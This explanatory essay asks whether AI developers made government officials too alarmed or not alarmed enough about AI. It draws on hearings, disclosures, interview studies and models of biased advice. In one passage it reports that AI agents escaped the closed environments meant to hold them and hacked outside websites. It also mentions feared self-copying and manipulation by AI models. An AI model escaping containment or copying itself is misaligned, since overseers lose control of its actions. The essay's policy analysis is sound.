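# Did AI companies make government officials too alarmed about AI, or not alarmed enough?

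## What are the two complaints about officials' reliance on AI companies?

Since 2023, governments in Washington, London and Brussels have made policy on advanced AI while knowing less about it than the companies that build it. Much of what officials (elected politicians, appointees and civil servants involved in AI policy) believe about the technology came from developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Throughout this period, critics have made two conflicting complaints about this reliance. Some say that executives exaggerated what AI would soon do, and that officials who believed them handed over influence and public money. Others say that the same companies convinced officials to worry too little about what could go wrong, which delayed regulation.

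The complaint about exaggeration centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a single AI system that matches people at most intellectual work, including the desk work of accountants, chemists and lawyers. Definitions vary, and some are openly commercial. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, points out that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. In 2025, the institute argued that developers describe AGI as close, say it would cure diseases and fix the climate, and warn that a rival will build it anyway. In its view, these claims make present drawbacks seem minor and restraint seem pointless, so officials who accept them will spend money, clear obstacles and decline to regulate. The institute thinks the Biden and Trump administrations both did this.

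The institute has some evidence that the premise was doubtful when officials heard it. In an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey only measures opinion, though, and the institute also exaggerates. It writes that firms constantly place AGI "months or weeks away", but its own notes cite the head of Google DeepMind predicting human-level AI in five to ten years.

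The best-documented case is in Europe. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in a budget speech that her officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". Critics pressed the Commission for its evidence. According to their open letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission eventually disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The letter had more than 70 signatories when RTÉ published *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and later had over 200. A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting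 human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had assumed, which is hard to reconcile with what von der Leyen said in the speech.

Two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the belief had a cost, because the Commission wrote the same expectation into its AI strategy and wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The sums they can tie to the Commission's own use of AI are more modest. An in-house project costs about 7 million euros over three years, and it runs on cloud contracts that cost nearly 200 million euros between 2020 and 2024. Some of that spending predates ChatGPT, so talk of AGI is unlikely to explain all of it. In the United States, The Nation (2026) makes a similar case about tax breaks for data centres and a Department of Energy programme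 that gives companies access to government datasets. The magazine reports that companies defend such support as necessary to reach AGI before China does.

The complaint that developers play down danger comes partly from people who have worked for them. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from disclosing it themselves. This establishes that companies had reason and opportunity to withhold information,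 but the signatories did not name a particular fact that a company had hidden from a particular official, and people under such agreements could hardly have done so.

They listed existential risk among the dangers, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity, for instance because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Other critics care more about present harms, which are harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy violations and lost work. In January 2024, for example, robocalls in New Hampshire used a faked voice of Joe Biden to persuade people not to vote.

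The scientist and author Gary Marcus makes both complaints. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, Marcus (2024) accuses the industry of overstating how good its AI is and understating the need to regulate it. His example of understatement is Microsoft's chief economist, who said in May 2023 that governments should wait for at least a little real harm before writing rules. The two complaints are compatible because a company can exaggerate what next year's model will do while playing down the harm this year's model may cause.

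Critics disagree about whether companies are exaggerating or being candid when they warn that their own products are dangerous. Marcus counts such warnings as advertising, because they make the AI sound smarter than it is. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the executives were saying the same things before they had AI companies. How to judge a warning's effect on an official also depends a good deal on whether the official came away thinking that AI would soon be powerful or that it would soon be dangerous.

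### Why officials depend on developers

Both complaints assume that officials could not check what AI companies told them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, where the regulated company knows more about its product than the regulator can find out. For example, if a developer watches its new model break into a test network, no official will learn of it unless the developer tells them.

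Developers know which data went into a model, what safety problems came up during its development and how it did on internal tests, but policymakers often do not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Outsiders cannot find out by rebuilding the model, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a cost that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also keep internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure.

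Officials know least about the AI systems that companies use internally. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model only the company's staff can use produces none of this information. They compare this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies must file protocols and results before and during testing. AI law requires much less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from late 2025, cover internal use, but they require confidential summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, and neither gives anyone an independent way to verify what companies report. A 2025 federal bill would let regulators demand code and model weights (the numbers that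 make up a trained model), but only if they already knew which company to investigate. At the extreme, *The Closing Window* (2026) warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

Governments have set up their own testing bodies to narrow the gap. The American one, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November 2026 it was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has had to rely on developers to hand over models voluntarily. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) that both companies might keep their newest models from the institute, and that Anthropic had twice declined to submit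 a model within a month.

Dependence of this kind invites regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends rules to serve itself rather than the public. An example would be a safety licence that only the largest developers can afford. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law professor's case against technology-specific rules, traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Capture can begin when agencies without the expertise to regulate a new technology ask the industry for guidance. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected harms of AI, expresses less concern about the text of rules than about how much a few corporations influence which dangers people think about. But officials can depend on an industry without being captured by it, as they do when they rely on drug companies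 for facts and still turn down their drugs.

### How the information reaches officials

Testimony is the most visible channel. It is often given under oath, but the oath is a limited safeguard. When a senator asked Altman about his finances in 2023, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus, who testified beside him, complains that this left out an indirect stake through the investment firm Y Combinator. Hearings do let officials compare witnesses. In October 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture to the New York City Council. One of them, the engineer Jacob Coxon, thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reported that current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing that their systems were improving people's lives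 and that they were intensely focused on safety.

Private meetings leave much less of a record, and this is the largest gap in the evidence about who told officials what. Amodei was among the technology leaders who met the heads of the G7 countries in June 2026, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). Reporters at least knew about that meeting. Two months later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House and the companies working out safety measures whose details remained largely confidential. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records of the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to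 Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Companies also write to governments. When an agency invites comments on a proposed rule, developers and their critics can both file them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) treats these comments as a way for evidence to reach regulators. Demonstrations are more vivid than written comments and easier to stage. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person draw and comment in real time. Google later conceded that it had assembled the video from still images and dubbed the voice afterwards. Officials who saw the video were no better able to detect this than anyone else.

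The most informative documents officials get are probably safety reports, which developers write themselves. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. They also have to send regulators reports that the public does not see, under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that it is still unclear what those reports should include about models that developers use internally. Company lobbyists work across all these channels and compete with think tanks, campaign groups and academics for officials' attention.

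### The period in brief

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Altman testified to the US Senate, and later that month hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. By early 2025 the talk had turned to opportunity. In January President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February von der Leyen told leaders in Paris that past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was about action (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*), which included a push to mobilise 200 billion euros of investment, as Fortune (2025) reported. In June the Trump administration renamed its testing centre CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Governments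 turned back towards control in 2026, but unevenly. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. In September Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that development should slow. Trump called fears about AI a hoax and, in the same month, signed a voluntary safety agreement with the companies. By November the testing centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

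### Two rival explanations

Both complaints treat companies as the main influence on officials, which they may not have been. Safety-advocacy groups may have alarmed officials instead. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose think tank published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, said something close to this in an interview preserved in Globeistan's *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor*. He said the letter made the fear respectable and that politicians began asking tough questions. He was crediting his own campaign, so the claim needs outside support. There is some in von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament that September, which quoted the extinction statement organised by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety. But the executives had signed the statement too, so it is hard to say whose message she was repeating.

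The other rival explanation is that events alarmed officials. In the months before September 2026, AI agents from leading developers escaped the closed environments meant to hold them and hacked into outside websites, and agents also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). An official might find such incidents more persuasive than any briefing. But the influence of events is hard to separate from that of the companies, because the companies often report what happened. Bengio and colleagues, for example, relied partly on AI companies' security analysis when they wrote that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks.

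## Did companies tell officials that AI was powerful, dangerous or both?

An official can be alarmed about AI in two ways. Capability urgency is the belief that much more powerful AI is coming soon and that government must respond, for whatever reason. Risk urgency is the belief that AI may soon cause serious harm and that government must prevent it. A minister who expects AI to transform the economy within five years, and fears that a rival country will get there first, has strong capability urgency but perhaps no risk urgency. A minister who worries about faked voices in next month's election can have risk urgency without any opinion about AGI.

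The two beliefs lead to different policies. Officials who believe AI is becoming powerful have reason to put public money into data centres, build power stations and speed up permits. If they believe it is dangerous, they are more likely to want safety checks before release, licences, or slower development. Officials who believe both have a harder choice, because testing takes time and can seem to let a rival get ahead, and they may end up acting on only one belief. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023, but by 2025 she was repeating executives' forecasts of human-level reasoning and promoting investment.

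A company can also make officials more convinced that AI is powerful and less convinced that it is dangerous. Suppose an executive tells a senator that AI will match human experts within four years and that safety rules would only help China. If both claims went beyond the evidence, the senator would expect too much of the technology and worry too little about its dangers, and the company could fairly be accused of both exaggerating AI's abilities and playing down its risks.

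### What the companies said

Anthropic has consistently told officials that AI is both powerful and dangerous. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and wrote that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. A month later, the company asked the US government for both more electricity for data centres and more testing of models.

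Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, played down both the power and the danger of AI. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was very premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. Meta did not stick to this modest view of the technology. Three months later, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company was trying to build general intelligence.

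The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, described AI as very promising and not very dangerous. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would kill everyone a category error and said the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI. Nvidia, which sells the chips countries need for AI, has made a similar case. At a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned against fear-driven talk about AI and said the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

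None of these companies took the remaining view, that AI is weak but still dangerous. This is unsurprising, because a company has little to gain from calling its own product both poor and harmful. Gary Marcus did take that view, at the May 2023 Senate hearing that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*. He said that AGI was not close and suggested it might be 50 years away. But he wanted a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before any company released a system to 100 million people, because existing systems were unreliable and could produce persuasive lies on a huge scale.

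The table sorts these messages by whether each would make a listener more or less alarmed about AI. It does not show whether that reaction would have been justified.

| | Raises risk urgency | Lowers risk urgency |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises capability urgency** | OpenAI, May 2023: AI could do great good and "go quite wrong", so license the most powerful models. Anthropic, July 2023 to autumn 2026: very powerful AI is near and could cause catastrophe. | OpenAI, May 2025: AGI is a few years away, and heavy rules could lose the race. Andreessen Horowitz, June 2023: AI will save the world. Nvidia, September 2026: the worst outcome is being left behind. |
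| **Lowers capability urgency** | No company. Marcus, May 2023: AGI is far off, but today's unreliable systems need review. | Meta's LeCun, October 2023: AI cannot yet learn like a cat, so fears of catastrophe are premature. |

LeCun and Andreessen were addressing the public, so officials may not have heard them. The other messages, except Amodei's statement about Paris, went directly to legislators or ministers. OpenAI is the only company in the table that changed its position, as Sam Altman's two appearances before the Senate show.

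### Altman in May 2023

Altman testified to a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, at a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.". The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment, and that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

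Altman did not mention extinction at the hearing, though he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. Senator John Kennedy raised the most extreme danger when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us". Altman was more specific about dangers when senators asked what rules he wanted, mentioning models that could manipulate people's beliefs, copy themselves onto outside computers or help create new biological agents. He also called election disinformation one of his greatest concerns.

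Altman was more cautious about how powerful AI was. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he compared such models to a much larger version of a phone's auto-complete. He was vague about timing and gave senators no date to plan around. He said that reaching AGI "may take a long time, I'm not sure", and later that more capable systems were "maybe not, not super far" away.

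The most concrete thing Altman offered was a licensing proposal. When Kennedy asked what he would do if he could write the rules, Hendrix recorded him giving three steps:

1. Create an agency that licenses any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and that can take the licence away.
2. Write safety standards, with specific tests for dangerous abilities that a model must pass before release.
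3. Require audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for requiring a licence should fall. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power used to build a model, but that he would prefer a list of dangerous abilities. He wanted lighter treatment for small companies, researchers and open-source projects, whose code or models anyone can use. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems leading towards AGI, not for what models could do at the time. In writing, he was a little more tentative, saying the government "should consider" licensing or registration.

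Altman warned senators about future models but said the benefits of the ones OpenAI was selling vastly outweighed their risks. He also opposed a six-month pause in development, arguing that tests and standards mattered more than a fixed delay. (The transcript prints this answer under Senator Josh Hawley's name.) Asked what could go wrong with a new agency, he said it could slow American industry so much that China or someone else moved ahead.

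The senators responded strongly to the request for regulation. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham was incredulous when IBM's Christina Montgomery said that existing agencies could handle most of the issues, and Peter Welch later said he had concluded that Congress absolutely had to create an agency. But some senators were already worried before any witness spoke. Blumenthal had called job losses perhaps his biggest nightmare, and Hawley had asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Some of the senators had met Altman or the other witnesses privately, so their opening remarks may already have reflected what companies told them.

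### Altman in May 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written testimony, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he recalled that his co-founder had told a 2016 hearing that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching it during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. Altman admitted that AGI was "a weakly defined term". He used it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. That definition gives OpenAI a lot of room to claim it has reached AGI.

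He also told senators that AI agents would help to run businesses in 2025, that AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026, and that robots could take over routine physical tasks in 2027. He wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and that all of this would need more chips, energy and supercomputers.

Altman spent one short paragraph on the dangers of AGI. He said that it would create "new risk areas" and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly by having people attack them. He also said the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He gave more space to another threat, that an authoritarian version of AI would prevail over an American one, which is a warning but also an argument for building faster.

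Altman did not repeat his 2023 proposal that an agency license powerful models and that the models pass safety tests before release. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. His 2023 proposal was also a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was loaded, but Altman did not distinguish a heavy-handed process from a well-designed one.

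Altman was also less supportive than the other witnesses of a much milder measure. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, needed to set them for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). He later said he was happy for government to adopt standards once the industry had worked out what they should be.

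Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from Altman's 2023 appearance. That is true of licensing but too strong for the rest, because he still expressed caution, though mostly when senators asked. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". He supported a risk-based approach and called outside testers critical, though in reply to a senator's question about voluntary tests. Near the end, Senator John Fetterman asked about the singularity, the idea that AI might begin to improve itself and change society beyond recognition. Altman said AI tools would be capable of "things that we can't quite wrap our heads around" and called for "humility and some caution".

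Between 2023 and 2025, Altman came to predict powerful AI sooner and more firmly, while his warnings became shorter and the rules he proposed became lighter. If more powerful AI is more dangerous, as he argued in 2023, a nearer date should have strengthened the case for testing. He explained to Schatz that he had "learned more about how the world works" and was more afraid of policy going too far. His main evidence was that OpenAI's new products reached Europe late. That is a real drawback, but he did not weigh it against the harms he had described two years earlier.

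The setting may explain some of the change. Blumenthal had invited witnesses to discuss oversight, while Cruz opened his hearing by attacking European regulation and the Biden administration's AI policy. But Altman chose what went into his written testimony and could have repeated the 2023 proposal there.

Altman may have been more alarming in private than in either public appearance. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Gary Peters said Altman had told him in a meeting the year before that AI could eliminate upwards of 70% of jobs. (The transcript has "limited", apparently a mishearing.) Altman did not dispute this and replied that the change "could be pretty fast". He did not mention job losses in his written testimony.

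### When executives lowered expectations

Executives have sometimes tried to lower expectations of AI, which counts against the idea that they always exaggerate. On 20 January 2025, after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman posted on X that the company had not built it and would not deploy it the following month. He told fans to cut their expectations "100x". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had also complained of vague hype and said that many research problems remained unsolved.

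But Altman was correcting a rumour about the next few weeks, and he did not withdraw his longer-term forecasts. Earlier that month he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. The post was also aimed at enthusiasts on social media, so it is poor evidence of what he told officials. The next day he stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure.

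Altman sometimes lowered expectations when speaking to officials. In 2023 he told senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer and were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". In 2025, when Cruz asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had shaken American markets that January, he said it was "not a huge deal". That answer made China seem less of a threat, although it also talked down a competitor. But at the same hearing he said that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time".

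### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood by autumn 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI was again telling officials that AI was powerful and dangerous. It was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its hacking ability, a rating that requires stronger safeguards under the company's own rules. The Trump administration had already reviewed the model. Axios reported that the government's voluntary framework for such reviews could give officials access for up to 30 days. Altman called the review productive and said that working closely with the safety institutes in America, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. His statement is hard to reconcile with Kelly's report the same month that OpenAI might withhold its newest models from the British institute.

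Altman now described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists", and criticised both "doomerism" in pursuit of power and "blind optimism" that ignored the risks. He said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after his 2023 testimony, and blamed its failure on how fast the technology moved and how hard it is to get Congress to do big things. He did not mention that in 2025 he had given senators reasons to go slowly. His forecast was as bold as ever. He said officials, who know less than the companies about future models, should "take our word for it" that much more capable ones were coming soon.

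Anthropic had changed its message less, but was asking for more. Amodei had warned a Senate subcommittee about biological attacks in 2023, and by September 2026 he was calling for AI development to slow down. Altman agreed. The two companies were therefore closer on the dangers of AI than in May 2025, though Altman still praised a review that companies could decline. Nvidia had not joined them. At the G20 meeting where Altman presented OpenAI as centrist, Huang told the ministers not to be left behind, and many of them nodded.

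## How could anyone tell whether a company's information misled an official?

The ministers who nodded when Huang told them not to be left behind may have believed him. They may also have agreed with him already, or simply been polite. A company inflates an official's urgency if its information leaves the official more alarmed than the evidence at the time warranted, and deflates it if the official ends up less alarmed than that. Anyone who makes either charge has to prove four things:

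1. The company said it.
2. The official believed it.
3. The belief was wrong on the evidence then available.
4. The official would have believed otherwise without it.

If any of these links is missing, the company did not mislead the official, although it may still have behaved badly. For example, a lobbyist who lies in a briefing has not misled the minister if the minister ignores it.

Transcripts show what executives said at hearings, but not what they said in private. Altman's private estimate of job losses became public because a senator repeated it a year later. Concealment is harder to prove, because a critic has to show that the company knew the fact it left out, which usually takes a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee.

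It is also hard to know what officials believed. A forecast of human-level AI is useful in a budget speech even if the speaker isn't sure of it. There is better evidence that officials believed a forecast if they repeated it in a private memo, or acted on it by spending money they would rather have spent elsewhere.

The last link is usually the hardest to test, because it concerns something that did not happen. Researchers can sometimes test it by experiment. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes giving randomly chosen state legislators information about a bill and seeing how their positions changed. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran a similar experiment on AI policy and found that expert information raised state legislators' engagement by 28% compared with a control group, while narratives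 raised it by 34%. But this second experiment measured engagement rather than belief, and researchers can't randomly assign senators to private meetings with Altman.

For real cases, the best substitute is often to compare what an official said before and after hearing from a company. Some senators, for instance, sounded worried before Altman testified in May 2023, so his testimony cannot explain all of their alarm. Comparing officials who met a company with officials who did not is less reliable, because a company's view can reach people it never briefed. Lawmakers take cues from better-informed colleagues, according to the Niskanen Center.

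Von der Leyen's budget speech meets this test better than most cases. The Commission's disclosure of her sources shows what the companies said and makes it likely that she believed them. It is less clear whether her belief was wrong at the time, because the researchers surveyed in early 2025 doubted current methods rather than a particular date. The disclosure also does not show what the Commission would have thought without the three executives. If it already wanted more data centres, it might have found its forecast elsewhere.

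### Why hindsight is not enough

An official's beliefs about the future are estimates of probability, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate was reasonable. If an official gives a danger a 30% chance and it never happens, the estimate may still have been right, since such dangers should fail to happen seven times in ten. Also, if an official acts on a warning and prevents the harm, the warning will later look like a false alarm.

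Knowing the outcome also makes it harder to judge fairly. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported that people who were told how an event had supposedly turned out rated that outcome as more likely and changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. Both effects appeared even when the reported outcome was false. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, say the problem is that people can't recapture the uncertainty they felt beforehand, and count more than 800 papers on it. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, two of which failed. The point about probabilities would hold even if the bias were small.

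A fairer method is to use only material that existed when the official formed the belief, such as surveys, published test results and forecasts by people with no financial interest. Outcomes become more useful when a company has made many forecasts, because a critic can check whether most of the things it called likely happened.

Whether an official was misled can also depend on whose evidence counts. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a model can hack into banks, and the developer tells a minister nothing. The minister's calm may be reasonable given what the public knows, but badly wrong given what the developer knows. A charge of concealment therefore has to take into account the evidence the company held. Public evidence is often enough to support a charge of exaggeration, unless the company claims to have seen something that outsiders have not.

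### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will gain some dangerous capability within two years, such as the ability to shut down a power grid without human help. A developer then warns the official that this will happen. The developer benefits from seeming important, so it sometimes warns when it shouldn't. There is a 90% chance it would give this warning if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it were not.

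Imagine 100 officials in this position. The danger is real for 30 of them, and 27 of those hear a warning. It is not real for the other 70, but 42 of them hear a warning anyway. That makes 69 warnings, of which 27 are true, so an official who hears one should raise the estimate from 30% to 39%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

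A second official trusts the company too much and thinks it raises false alarms with probability only 0.1. This official expects 7 false warnings rather than 42, and so raises their estimate to 27 out of 34, or 79%. The company gave both officials the same warning, perhaps sincerely. The 40-point gap comes entirely from the second official underestimating how often the company raises false alarms.

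Another company might prefer to calm officials. Suppose it offers reassurance with probability 0.9 when there is no danger, and with probability 0.6 when there is. An official who knows this and hears the reassurance should lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to 22%. A trusting official, who thinks the company would offer reassurance with probability only 0.1 if there were danger, lowers it to 5%.

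| The official... | Belief after a warning | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| knows the company's habits | 39% | 22% |
| trusts the company too much | 79% | 5% |
| ignores the company | 30% | 30% |

The bottom row matters because many critics advise officials to disregard what companies say about their own products. Suppose the danger is real and the warning truthful, but the official ignores it because the company has something to gain. The official stays at 30% when the warning justified 39%. Distrusting a warning can therefore leave an official less alarmed than the evidence warrants, just as trusting a reassurance can. An official is right to ignore the warning only if the company would be equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real.

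An official can learn more when a company departs from its usual message. Belief should fall to about 10% if the company that usually warns says nothing, and rise to 63% if the company that usually reassures declines to do so. Both changes are bigger than the expected message would justify, so there is reason to notice when an executive who usually promises a lot tells people to expect less.

Officials can also easily misjudge repeated warnings. Hearing a warning from three companies with the same habits should raise an official's estimate to 59% if each company reached it independently, but the estimate should stay at 39% if two were just repeating the first. Von der Leyen relied on three executives, but they all worked in one industry and could read each other's forecasts, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been.

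Real officials have a harder job, because nobody tells them how often a company raises false alarms. They have to estimate that rate from the company's record. AI developers have short records, with few dangers that anyone has clearly confirmed or ruled out.

### The economics of interested advice

Economists have studied what an adviser with a stake in a decision can credibly tell the person making it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an adviser who knows the facts sends a message to a decision-maker, who then chooses an action that affects them both. In the basic version, the message affects them only by influencing that action, and the decision-maker cannot check whether it is true.

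In a simple model, the true level of danger lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The official wants the government's response to match the danger, while the company wants a response 0.05 higher. If the official took the company's figure at face value, the company would report 0.05 more than the true level. The official would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would add more, and exact figures would soon become meaningless.

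With these numbers, the company can credibly distinguish at most three broad categories of danger: below about 0.13, from there to 0.47, and above 0.47. It has no reason to claim a higher category than the true one, because the official would then respond more strongly than even the company wants. The top category is the widest, so a company that wants more alarm is least precise when the danger is greatest. It can be more precise if its interests are closer to the official's. If it wants a response at least 0.25 higher than the official would choose, the official learns nothing from what it says.

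In this model the official understands the company's motives and corrects for them, but people in laboratory experiments often do not. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments that shares its title with the 1982 paper, describe senders who told the truth more than the theory predicts and receivers who believed too much. In one experiment, buyers often accepted sellers' overoptimistic descriptions of an asset and bid more than it was worth. This makes the trusting official in the example fairly realistic, although a minister has staff and more time than an experimental volunteer.

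Blume and colleagues also discuss a remedy, consulting two informed advisers and playing them off against each other. In some versions of the model, this gets the whole truth out of them even though both are biased, but both need to know the facts. When Marcus testified beside Altman, the senators got a second opinion, but Marcus could not see OpenAI's internal tests.

It also matters whether anyone can check a claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which an adviser can say anything with models in which the adviser can withhold facts but not falsify them. A forecast of AGI within four years is close to the first case, since nobody can verify it when the executive makes it. A test result that an inspector could audit is closer to the second. Companies therefore have more room to exaggerate about the future and more reason to withhold facts about the present.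 An official can treat a company's refusal to share a test result as a bad sign, but only if the official knows the test took place.

### What policy experts have seen companies do

The most useful study of real policymaking is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Thirteen were with experts based in America, and the others covered the European Union and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI, and six came up most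 often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies host workshops on which AI risks deserve attention |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of training data and publicise favourable uses |
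| Status | 7 | Elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

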